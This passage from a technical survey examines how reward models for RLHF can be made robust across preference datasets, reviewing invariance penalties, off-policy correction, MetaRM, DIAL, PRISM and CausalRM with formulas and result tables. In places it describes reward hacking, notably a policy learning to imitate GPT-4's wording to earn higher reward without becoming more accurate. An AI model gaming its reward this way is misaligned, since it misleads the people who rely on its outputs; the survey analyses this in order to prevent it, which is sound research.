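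ISR-Cov looks more attractive with so few sources, but it assumes that the spread of true quality is the same in every source, which is doubtful for preference data. If one source pairs strong responses with weak ones and another pairs near equals, ISR-Cov would treat quality as a shortcut and remove it.

### More pairs do not replace more sources

A developer who cannot find more sources may be able to collect more pairs from the existing ones. Ahuja and colleagues worked out how much data IRM needs. If the labeling rule is the same in every environment, the following amounts bring each method's risk within ν of the best possible:

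$$n_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} = \max\Big\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big\}$$

L is the largest possible loss, L' the largest slope, |𝓗| the number of candidate models, δ the chance of failure, and ϵ the largest penalty that IRM tolerates. With a million candidates and a 5 percent chance of failure, the first term for IRM is only 4 percent larger than the amount for pooled training. The second term does not depend on the number of candidates, so it matters less as models become more complex.

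IRM has an advantage when the label or a hidden cause produces the shortcut. For linear models, it then gets within √ϵ of the ideal weights if the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ϵ², so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. This guarantee also requires enough diverse environments. If the outcome is a polynomial of degree p in n input dimensions, the number of environments has to grow as n^p. With 100 dimensions and a polynomial of degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

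The advantage can also be small in practice. Ahuja and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which a hidden cause linked color and label. IRM had a test error of 45 percent on it, compared with about 70 percent for pooled training and 50 percent for guessing.

A more recent analysis concerns pooled training itself. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a minimum number N of examples per domain, given E domains and a target excess loss ϵ:

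$$N \ge \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2 E} + \frac{\kappa\, d_{vc}}{\epsilon\, m}$$

The constants χ, κ and m depend on the loss and the noise, and d_vc measures the model's complexity. Adding domains shrinks the first term but not the second, so thousands of tiny sources would not be enough.

The proof wrongly assumes that one shared model fits the training examples at least as well as a separate best model for each domain. In fact, the separate models fit at least as well as the shared one. Suppose one source always prefers the longer response and another always prefers the shorter one. No single model can fit both, no matter how many pairs they contain, but the formula implies that one could with enough pairs. The result therefore cannot hold in general for preference datasets with different labeling rules.

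Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, pursue a more modest goal: a model whose error stays below a threshold on most new domains. They assume that some model stays below this threshold on all domains. Their learner minimizes the worst error over the training domains, much like Group DRO. The number of training domains it needs depends on how many different patterns of success and failure the candidate models can show across domains. It needs very few if all domains resemble each other.

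Similar domains thus make this goal easier but IRM's task harder. This is because Dwork and colleagues draw the training and test domains at random from the same population, while supporters of IRM hope to handle a source where a shortcut reverses. Even with random sampling, a reward model that fails on a fifth of all sources would have a 51 percent chance of doing well on three sources, and a developer would need 14 to bring that chance below 5 percent. Public preference datasets are also not a random sample, since many of their creators used the same models and judges.

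### When environments are too similar

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, argue that IRMv1 is especially unreliable with similar environments. They prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the penalty in each environment obeys

$$g_e^2 \le 2L\delta$$

where L limits how fast the slope g_e can change as the output multiplier w changes. If the slope were any steeper, a small change in w would push the loss below zero, which is impossible.

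Yoshida and Slavakis bring in similarity between environments when they interpret the theorem, but it is not part of the theorem itself. If the environments are alike, a shortcut can achieve a low loss in all of them, and the bound then guarantees a small penalty. This argument is weak for preference data because the labels are so noisy. For a reward model that uses only length on HH-RLHF and SHP, the bound is 0.12, more than 2,000 times the actual penalty of 0.00005.

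Their conclusion still holds for preference data, for a simpler reason. If the longer response wins a share q + h of the pairs in one source and q − h in another, the IRMv1 penalty at the best shared margin a is a²h². Halving the gap between the two shares reduces the penalty to a quarter, even if the loss stays high.

The paper's experiments test similarity more directly. Yoshida and Slavakis generated data in which five useful features, plus some noise, determine an outcome, and five shortcuts are noisy copies of that outcome. Each environment has a number that sets both the spread of the useful features and the noise in the shortcuts. The table shows the average squared error between the weights learned with IRMv1 and the ideal weights, which are 1 for each useful feature and 0 for each shortcut.

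| Training environments | Error on useful features | Error on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.57 |

With two environments, the errors grew steadily as the environments became more alike. For the closest pair, the error on useful features exceeded 1.0, which is the error a model would get by ignoring them. Five closely spaced environments did worse than three spread over a wider range. Adding a fourth environment within the same range did not help, though each figure averages only three runs and some varied widely.

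As a remedy, Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope of each example before averaging, then add a term for how much the results vary between environments. On Colored MNIST, this raised test accuracy from 64.7 to 68.1 percent, with settings tuned on test data. On PACS, which contains photographs, cartoons and other styles of image, pooled training still did slightly better. With noisy preference labels, the change would also make training shrink the margins of perfectly stable features. At its best margin, a feature that is right 75 percent of the time in every source has no penalty under IRMv1 but a penalty of 0.23 under the new version.

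### How many sources preference data offers

A developer who trains on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP has three environments, which under the linear result can rule out at most two independent shortcuts. Reward models are known to favor long responses, lists, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Ruling out all four would take five environments if they were independent. Some overlap, since lists often make a response longer, but "confident tone" may cover several habits of wording, and any shortcuts nobody has identified also add to the number of environments needed.

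More sources exist. Counting the three releases of HelpSteer as one, at least 16 were publicly available in 2026.

| Origin of the labels | Sources |
|---|---|
| People who compared or rated responses | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer, WebGPT, OpenAI's summary comparisons, MultiPref, PRISM, Arena |
| Votes on forum posts | SHP, Stack |
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, Distilabel-Capybara, Distilabel-Orca |
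| Other methods | UltraInteract, RLCD, RAIL |

Not all of these sources can serve as environments for the same reward model. PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL are about harmlessness, UltraInteract is about reasoning problems, and the summaries belong to a separate task. That leaves 12 sources of general preferences. If the three that GPT-4 labeled count as one, there are ten, enough to rule out nine shortcuts in a linear model. But this count also assumes that crowdworkers, Reddit voters and GPT-4 share a labeling rule apart from their shortcuts, which is doubtful. The number of useful sources may be closer to three, the number of collection rounds in HH-RLHF, than to ten.

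Developers already mix many of these datasets. Ye and colleagues trained on a collection of eight sources with about 796,000 pairs. GPT-4 labeled three of the sources, which supply 45 percent of the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls what appears to be the same collection Preference 700K, and reports that two other strong open reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, were trained on it. A new dataset labeled by one of these models will probably repeat patterns from the same eight sources.

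Sources with the same judge add little because their shortcuts have nearly the same strength. In the earlier example, suppose the third source is a near copy of A, and its preferred responses lead by 0.41 on length and 0.19 on formatting. The misleading combination then has a lead of 0.452, compared with 0.447 in A and B. Each source would need about 400,000 pairs for this difference to be twice its standard error, whereas source C would need only about 160. A developer who adds the near copy therefore still has, in practice, only two environments.

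Replacing GPT-4 with another AI judge may not help much. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of 300 pairs from a synthetic dataset, while people agreed on nearly 80 percent. If two judges agree on 90 percent of pairs, their win rates for the longer response can differ by at most 10 percentage points, and only if all their disagreements go in the same direction. Those disagreements could still be concentrated on a shortcut, so comparing the judges on pairs that differ greatly in length or formatting would be more informative than overall agreement.

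Generating responses with related models also reduces variety. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The developers generated more pairs by asking a stronger model for bad responses and a weaker one for good responses. This method of making pairs is new, but both models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, so their responses may be similar in length and style.

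PRISM records demographic and cultural information about each user (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), so a developer could treat groups of users as environments. Small groups would not provide the thousands of pairs needed to detect modest differences in a shortcut, and larger groups may differ in their values as well as their habits.

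## Treating the response-generating model as an environment

Groups of labelers differ in their values as well as their habits. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same labelers and changing which models or people write the responses they compare. Each writer's responses then form one environment.

### Same judges, different writers

Dividing preference data by response-generating model meets most of the earlier criteria for environments. The same labelers can judge many models' responses to the same prompts, so the labeling rule can stay fixed while length, formatting and tone vary. New models are also easy to find. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes image-related preference data for which annotators compared responses from a pool of recent models, which the developers updated weekly.

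The same kind of change occurs when a reward model is used in reinforcement learning, because it has to score responses from an updated policy that did not exist when the labelers made their choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this drift to covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule that links them to labels does not. A reward model that works across many response-generating models might also work for the updated policy.

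The nearest precedent comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied the IRMv1 penalty to such a reward function in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, treating each demonstrator as an environment. They assumed that all demonstrators pursue the same goal but prefer different ways of reaching it. In a grid world, three groups of demonstrators took different paths to the same corner, and most of the demonstrations followed one path. The reward function overfitted to that path without the penalty but accounted for all three with it.

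They also learned rewards from 10 demonstrations for each of five simulated robots, then trained new policies on those rewards after changing the robots' physics. When they changed body mass, the penalty helped three robots and did not hurt the other two, but they picked the best penalty strengths separately for each robot. The rewards came from a classifier that separates demonstrations from the learner's own behavior, which is a different task from predicting a judge's preference.

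### If only the responses change

Response-generating models are attractive as environments because the labeling rule stays fixed across them, but this also weakens the case for an invariance penalty. As with datasets that differ only in their pairs, pooled training can learn the shared rule without the penalty if there is enough data covering the relevant responses and the reward model can represent the judges' true reward r*.

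If the reward model cannot represent r*, the best fit depends on the writer. Suppose judges like answers of about 300 words best:

$$r^*(L) = 2 - 2\Big(\frac{L-300}{200}\Big)^2$$

where L is the length in words. The starting policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words, and the longer one wins 82 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, the policy writes 400 or 500 words, and the longer one wins 18 percent of the time. A reward model that can only add a fixed amount per word fits the first policy best with +1.5 per 100 words and the second with −1.5.

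Pooling equal numbers of pairs from the two policies gives a weight of zero and a loss of 0.69, no better than guessing. An invariance penalty would lead to the same weight, because the effect of length reverses between the policies. Adding a squared-length feature lets pooled training recover r*, and the loss falls to 0.47 for both policies. The linear model is too simple, and invariance does not fix that. A developer who cannot use a better model would do best to fit the linear model to pairs from the policy currently in training.

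### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) refit the reward model in this way without collecting new labels. They assume the reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so even with unlimited data from the starting policy π₁, the best reward model for π₁ is generally not the best one for a later policy πᵢ.

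To estimate the loss on πᵢ, they give more weight to the old pairs that πᵢ would be more likely to write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here ℓ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the probabilities are those each policy assigns to the preferred and rejected responses. The prompt probabilities cancel, and the label probabilities cancel because the labeling rule has not changed. Like IRM, the method therefore needs a fixed labeling rule, but it fits the reward model to one target policy, whereas IRM is meant to find features that work equally well for all policies.

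With N pairs, the resulting reward model r̃ comes close to r_i, the best available reward model for πᵢ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\tilde r) - \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(r_i) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

W is the largest weight, C the largest loss, δ the chance that the bound fails, and ℜ_N a measure of the reward model's complexity that shrinks as N grows. The weights can become very large because each is a product over tokens. If πᵢ makes every token 1 percent more likely in two responses of 106 tokens each, the weight is about 8. N must then grow by a factor of almost 70 to keep the second term equally small.

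In a small test with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, the exact weights worked. The reward model became more accurate on the current policy's actions, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds. For language models, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights to

$$w' = \left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1 + 0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001}$$

where P₁ and Pᵢ are the probabilities of the pair of responses under the two policies. No pair can then count more than 0.23 percent above normal. A pair of 106-token responses loses 10 percent of its weight only if the new policy makes its tokens about 39 percent less likely on average.

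Each round retrains the reward model with these weights and then trains the policy on 100,000 samples. The KL penalty now keeps the policy close to the previous round's policy instead of the starting one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, used in place of a human judge, labeled 278,496 pairs and later compared the policies' responses with the reference responses in each dataset. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's response.

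| Task and policy | DPO (%) | PPO or GRPO (%) | Corrected reward model, three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The method did best in all six settings, though it beat PPO by only about 3 points on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge in place of Skywork, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent. Full training took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

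Most of the gain appears to come from changing the reference policy for the KL penalty. In single runs on summaries, PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Changing only the reference policy raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. It is unclear whether the weights account for the remaining 4.2 points, because no ablation retrains the reward model with equal weights. Reducing the flattening by raising the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 did not consistently help either, as two-round win rates ranged from 70.0 to 74.4 percent with no clear trend.

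The method also needs the probability that the original writer assigned to each labeled response. A developer has this probability for their own starting policy, but not for Reddit comments or responses from closed models such as Bard.

### MetaRM

Another method samples new responses from the drifted policy without having them labeled. In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (AAAI 2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues noticed that reward models give increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy changes. Their method, MetaRM, trains the reward model to keep those scores apart while it learns from the original labels.

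1. Draw a batch of labeled preference pairs and a batch of prompts with several unlabeled responses each from the current policy.
2. Measure how far apart the reward model scores the unlabeled responses to each prompt.
3. Take a temporary step in the direction that increases this spread.
4. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss on the labeled pairs at the temporary parameters.
5. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original parameters, then discard the temporary ones.

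For k responses to one prompt, the spread is

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(\lvert r_i - r_j\rvert\big)$$

where r_i is the score of response i. With an approximation, Dou and colleagues show that the procedure adds η ∇L · ∇J to the preference loss L, where η is the size of the temporary step. Training thus favors parameters for which lowering the preference loss also increases the spread. This is close to the gradient-matching method Fish, with −J in place of a second environment's loss.

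The spread of scores does not indicate which response is better. Reversing the order of all scores leaves J unchanged, and a reward model can raise J by making its scores depend more strongly on length. The reward model therefore has to learn which response should score higher from the labeled pairs, whose responses were generated by the old models.

The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with HH-RLHF for dialogue and Reddit posts for summarization. They alternated between adapting the reward model and training the policy for several rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate against the starting model on helpfulness prompts rose from 39 to 73 percent by the third round, then fell to 67 percent in the fourth. The win rate on summaries peaked in the fourth round. The table compares the policy from the best round with other models on 100 prompts per task.

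| Opponent | Harmful prompts, win / loss (%) | Helpfulness prompts, win / loss (%) | Summaries, win / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69 / 3 | 73 / 4 | 78 / 17 |
| PPO | 54 / 15 | 65 / 5 | 62 / 31 |
| DPO | 49 / 35 | 58 / 7 | 59 / 35 |

Human judges also preferred MetaRM in all nine comparisons. With 100 prompts, its lead over DPO on harmful prompts could be due to chance, but its leads over PPO are larger than chance would be likely to produce. Some of the advantage over PPO may come from choosing the best of several rounds. In a separate test with prompts from other datasets, MetaRM beat PPO by 39 to 18 percent on helpfulness and by 40 to 26 percent on harmlessness.

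MetaRM spread the scores of the policy's new responses further apart, but it trains the reward model to do that. The reward model's accuracy on the original validation pairs was about the same as with ordinary training. Dou and colleagues don't report how accurately their reward models ranked labeled pairs from the drifted policy, and neither do Ackermann and colleagues in their language-model experiments. Both groups show better policies, which is indirect evidence of better rewards.

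### The writers in UltraFeedback

Developers who want to treat the response-generating model as an environment could start with UltraFeedback, in which a single judge, GPT-4, scored responses from 17 models. Cui and colleagues chose four different models at random for each prompt, so every comparison is between two models, and the natural environment is a pair of models. The 136 pairs average about 2,500 comparisons each, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points in a shortcut's strength.

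IRMv1 suits these environments better than V-REx, which also penalizes differences in difficulty between environments. Responses from two strong models are harder to rank than responses from a strong model and a weak one, so even a perfect reward model would have different losses across environments.

The response-generating models differ widely in quality. Their average scores in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* range from 4.50 for GPT-4 and 4.48 for GPT-3.5 down to 2.57 for Falcon-40B. GPT-4 also assigned the scores, so its top score may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

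A reward model could exploit these differences by learning to recognize the stronger model. Cui and colleagues anticipated this and included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style would appear at different levels of quality. Judging by the scores, this seems to have partly worked. The 70-billion-parameter WizardLM scored 4.14 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 3.44, with Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model between them at 3.78. But Falcon, Pythia and several other families have only one model in the pool, so their style still predicts their quality.

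Two experiments on policies give mixed evidence on how much the choice of writers matters. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training on 10,000 prompts with responses from only the strongest, middle or weakest writers gave average benchmark scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pool of 30 writers improved a policy's average score by 0.112 over the base model, while the 15 largest alone improved it by only 0.017. The smaller pool had fewer writers as well as stronger ones, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. Still, it suggests that removing weak writers to hide the identity cue could make the policy worse.

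### Is the writer's identity a shortcut?

Language models are easy to recognize from their text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could identify with very high accuracy which model wrote a text, and that shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy. *ReMoDetect* (2024) uses reward models to detect text from language models trained on human preferences.

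Reward models also seem to favor responses from some language models over others. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), they slightly favor responses from the language model they were built on. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project, which includes responses by Tulu models, also favored Tulu responses more than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

The clearest recent evidence about unseen generators comes from video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used only the names of the two video generators to predict which clip people would choose. On three benchmarks, this method predicted 74.1 to 78.2 percent of choices correctly, and it beat VideoReward, a leading reward model for video, on each. The paper then compared each generator's win rate in people's choices with its win rate according to VideoReward's scores.

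| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Wins according to people (%) | Wins according to VideoReward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes, in other versions | 64.6 | 70.9 |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1 | 40.9 |
| Sora | No | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6 | 41.1 |

VideoReward overrated the two generators it was trained on and underrated the two new ones. With four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that VideoReward favors familiar generators. A similar test for text would be easy to run by leaving some response-generating models out of the reward model's training data.

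The identity of the model that wrote an answer is sometimes legitimate evidence of the answer's quality. If a reward model cannot check a difficult fact, wording typical of GPT-4 is fair evidence that the answer is correct, because GPT-4's answers are correct more often than Falcon's. This cue helps most when the reward model compares answers from the same models that generated the responses in its training data.

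Relying on a writer's style becomes harmful when the reward model is used to train a policy. All the responses then come from the policy, so knowing which model wrote them doesn't help rank them. But the policy can learn to imitate GPT-4's wording without becoming more accurate, and the reward model would score it higher for that. An invariance penalty could help here because GPT-4's style predicts the winner well when its responses are compared with Falcon's but hardly at all when they are compared with GPT-3.5's, and the penalty could detect that difference. The penalty would usually make the reward model less accurate on responses from models seen in training.

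Comparing two responses from the same model removes the cue without a penalty. UltraFeedback contains no such pairs, but a developer can generate them easily. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes reward data that mixes responses from several models with sets sampled only from the best one, which makes the comparisons harder. Li and colleagues found that a reward model can learn most of what it needs from same-model pairs. In five of the eight kinds of pairs they created, both clips came from the same generator. Leaving out the other three kinds lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.9 points on three human-labeled benchmarks.

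### Accuracy on old responses and usefulness in training

If writer identity and other cues mislead a reward model mainly on new responses, accuracy on the original data poorly predicts the model's usefulness. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) examined this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models, or judges, are language models that read two stories and name the better one. "Answer-only" judges give only a verdict, while "thinking" judges write their reasoning first.

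A 32-billion-parameter reference judge trained on Reddit votes agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes. Smaller judges were trained on its verdicts on stories written by people. These smaller judges were then used to train policies through online DPO, which repeatedly samples new pairs from the current policy. The judges had therefore learned from human writing but were applied to text from a language model whose style kept changing.

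Thinking judges agreed with the reference judge on human stories more often than answer-only judges did at every size. Yet answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to the reference judge. On average, the best policy from an answer-only judge led by 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. The 95 percent intervals excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

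The gap also appeared within a single training run. A thinking judge's held-out accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy.

These results depend on the reference judge, which is an answer-only model and may share the other answer-only judges' weaknesses on new responses. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. Another AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reversal may have little to do with reasoning.

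Raychev and colleagues could not reliably match individual verdicts to responses during policy training, so they don't know how accurate each judge remained as the policy drifted. Measuring this would require sampling pairs from several stages of training and having the original labelers judge them. Those pairs would also be good environments for testing an invariance penalty, because the judges and prompts would stay the same and both responses in each pair would come from the same model.

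## What the reported gains on unseen data show

Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained with IRMv1, V-REx or gradient matching on several preference datasets, so the case for an invariance penalty still lacks a direct experiment. Ye and colleagues had suitable data from eight sources but pooled it. The two closest chatbot experiments, in which group invariant learning helped and V-REx did harm, trained policies rather than reward models.

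Several related studies report gains on unseen data, but most achieve them without comparing labeled sources. Their gains are therefore weaker evidence about cross-source penalties than words like "invariant" and "causal" in their titles suggest.

### Matching features between two domains

One approach uses unlabeled text from the new domain. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, call their version DIAL. A language model produces features h for each prompt and response, and two small networks use them. One network outputs the reward and learns from labeled pairs. The other, a critic c, learns to give high scores to text from the labeled domain and low scores to text from the target domain. The gap between its average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. Meanwhile,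 the language model learns to close that gap:

$$\min_{h,\,r}\ \max_{c}\ L_{\text{pref}}(r) + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{labeled}}[c(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[c(h)]\Big)$$

DIAL requires the features to have the same distribution in both domains, whereas IRM requires the label to depend on the features in the same way everywhere. DIAL's requirement can reduce accuracy when the domains differ in response quality. Suppose 50 percent of responses are good in the labeled domain and 80 percent are good in the target domain. A yes-or-no feature that detects good responses perfectly in the labeled domain is "yes" for half the responses there. Matching the distributions would make it "yes" for half the target responses too, so it would be wrong about at least 30 percent of all target responses.

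Two of the paper's four tests avoid this problem because both domains contain the same forum posts. In one, Wu and Choudhury translated SHP posts from English into Korean, Thai and Chinese. In the other, a language model rewrote SHP posts in formal English, and the original posts were the target domain. Reddit votes supplied the labels in both domains, so the labeling rule could not differ. The third test used ten labeled pairs and 130,000 unlabeled examples from a single safety dataset, CValues. The fourth moved from fragments of student essays to full essays.

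| Transfer | Labeled domain only | Best other method without target labels | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to three other languages, accuracy (%) | 62.1 | 61.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Formal to original posts, accuracy (%) | 67.1 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten pairs to full dataset, accuracy (%) | 84.5 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Fragments to essays, rank correlation | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

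DIAL did as well as training on target labels across languages and closed about half the gap in the next two rows. On essays, where the content changed too, it closed only a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method did slightly better. The content also changes between HH-RLHF and SHP, so the essay result is probably the best guide to how well feature matching would work between those datasets.

A small experiment on shortcuts is more encouraging. The task was to pick the odd one out in a list, such as an apple among four desserts. A reward model trained only on dessert lists can succeed by learning "not a dessert", which fails on lists of fruit. When the model was trained on one category and tested on another, average accuracy was 31.8 percent without DIAL and 55.9 percent with it, compared with 20 percent by chance. Accuracy improved for all 20 combinations of categories. Wu and Choudhury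 note that the method can still fail if it matches fruit in one domain with vegetables in the other and keeps the shortcut.

DIAL was also used during reinforcement learning, with the current policy's responses as the target domain. On a small set of borderline requests, the policy more quickly learned when to comply and when to refuse. This setup comes close to treating the response-generating policy as an environment, but it still uses labels from only one distribution.

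A developer who does not know where new data will come from has no target text whose features the model can match. The closest alternative is to match features across the training sources, as CORAL does, but CORAL showed no clear advantage over pooled training in DomainBed and WILDS.

### Removing shortcuts without comparing sources

PRISM, the method of Ye and colleagues, starts from a list of suspected shortcuts. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery. The loss then has two additions:

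$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2, \qquad K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r))^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big)$$

Here m is the margin, Φ_j the measured value of shortcut j, ω_j a scale, and α_j a weight, where the weights sum to 1. K is close to 1 when the two responses are alike on every measured shortcut. The shortcuts cannot explain the judge's choice in such a pair, so the loss requires a larger margin. With λ₁ at 0.1, its highest value in training, this increases a pair's influence by at most 10.5 percent. The correlation penalty therefore probably has a larger effect.

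That penalty can miss a bias toward longer responses, because it measures correlation over a whole batch of responses to different prompts, and the preference loss leaves the average reward for each prompt free. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and get rewards of 0 and 1, while the responses to another have 300 and 400 words and get rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. Reward and length are uncorrelated across the four responses, yet the longer response wins by a full point in both pairs. The list of features also oddly includes GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, so the formula as written discourages a reward that tracks helpfulness.

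PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning tests, compared with 84.7 for a pooled reward model with the same base model and apparently the same training data. The largest improvement was 6.7 points on reasoning. GRM, which adds a text-generation loss without specifying any shortcuts, scored 87.0.

RM-Bench tests for shortcuts more directly, because its hardest level pairs a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one. PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on this benchmark. But PRISM ranked only 46.9 percent of the hardest pairs correctly, which is below chance, and five of the 12 other reward models did better. The loophole would produce this result, but other stylistic cues could also explain it. PRISM had the highest overall score, 71.0 compared with 70.1 for the next model, but the models were trained on different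 data.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming shortcuts. Their method, CausalRM, divides the language model's features into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. An adversary is trained to predict the judges' choices from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network is trained to make that impossible. A decoder reconstructs the original features from both parts together, and a penalty limits how much information each part carries.

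The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF alone, and a single dataset gives no way to tell a shortcut from a real sign of quality. The training objective could even make the reward depend more on length. Length predicts preferences in HH-RLHF, so the adversary could use any length information in the non-causal part, and training pushes that information out. The decoder still needs it, so it would probably move to the causal part, where it can affect the reward.

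CausalRM did better than this argument predicts in an experiment with a planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues put a stock opening phrase before 80 percent of preferred responses and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data, and before 30 percent of both in the test data. Accuracy on HH-RLHF fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 for CausalRM. Removing the adversary made CausalRM worse. The limit on information may be what keeps the phrase out of the reward, but the experiments don't show why the method works.

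The results on unseen preference data are weaker.

| Test data | Standard reward model (%) | CausalRM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (familiar) | 70.6 | 72.3 | +1.7 |
| MT-Bench | 68.2 | 68.3 | +0.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 57.8 | 60.9 | +3.1 |
| SHP | 54.2 | 53.9 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.5 | 66.2 | +7.7 |
| Average of the four unseen sets | 59.7 | 62.3 | +2.6 |

Almost three-quarters of the gain on unseen data comes from TruthfulQA, which pairs correct reference answers with incorrect ones. The average gain on the other three sets is 1.0 point, less than the gain on familiar data. CausalRM gained nothing on SHP, which has different writers and judges and is the closest of the four to the kind of new source that supporters of invariance have in mind. Cui and colleagues' reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, reached 68.4 percent on SHP. The models were different, and the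 test pairs may have been too, but the gap suggests that the choice of training data matters more for SHP than the choice between these two methods.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with each reward model. On SHP prompts, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 55.0 percent of comparisons and the other policy in 18.7 percent, although the two reward models were about equally accurate on SHP pairs. As in the creative-writing experiments, a reward model's accuracy on existing pairs was a poor guide to its usefulness in training.

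### Penalties that compare environments

Only two of the five studies apply the IRMv1 penalty, and neither uses preference pairs. In the simpler version of their method, Ovinnikov and colleagues derive a compact formula for the penalty on demonstrator e:

$$P_e = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{r}[\varphi] \,\big\rVert^2$$

The first average is over the features of the demonstrator's own behavior, and the second is over the features of the behavior that the learned reward r predicts. Because the second average is the same for every demonstrator, the penalty can reach zero for all of them only if their average features agree, so it compares demonstrators directly. With preference pairs, IRMv1 only checks each source against its own margins, so a good result with demonstrations may not carry over to preference data.

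The table shows the average returns of the five simulated robots after the change in body mass. It compares rewards learned with no penalty, with a smoothness penalty that ignores who gave each demonstration, and with the IRMv1 penalty.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
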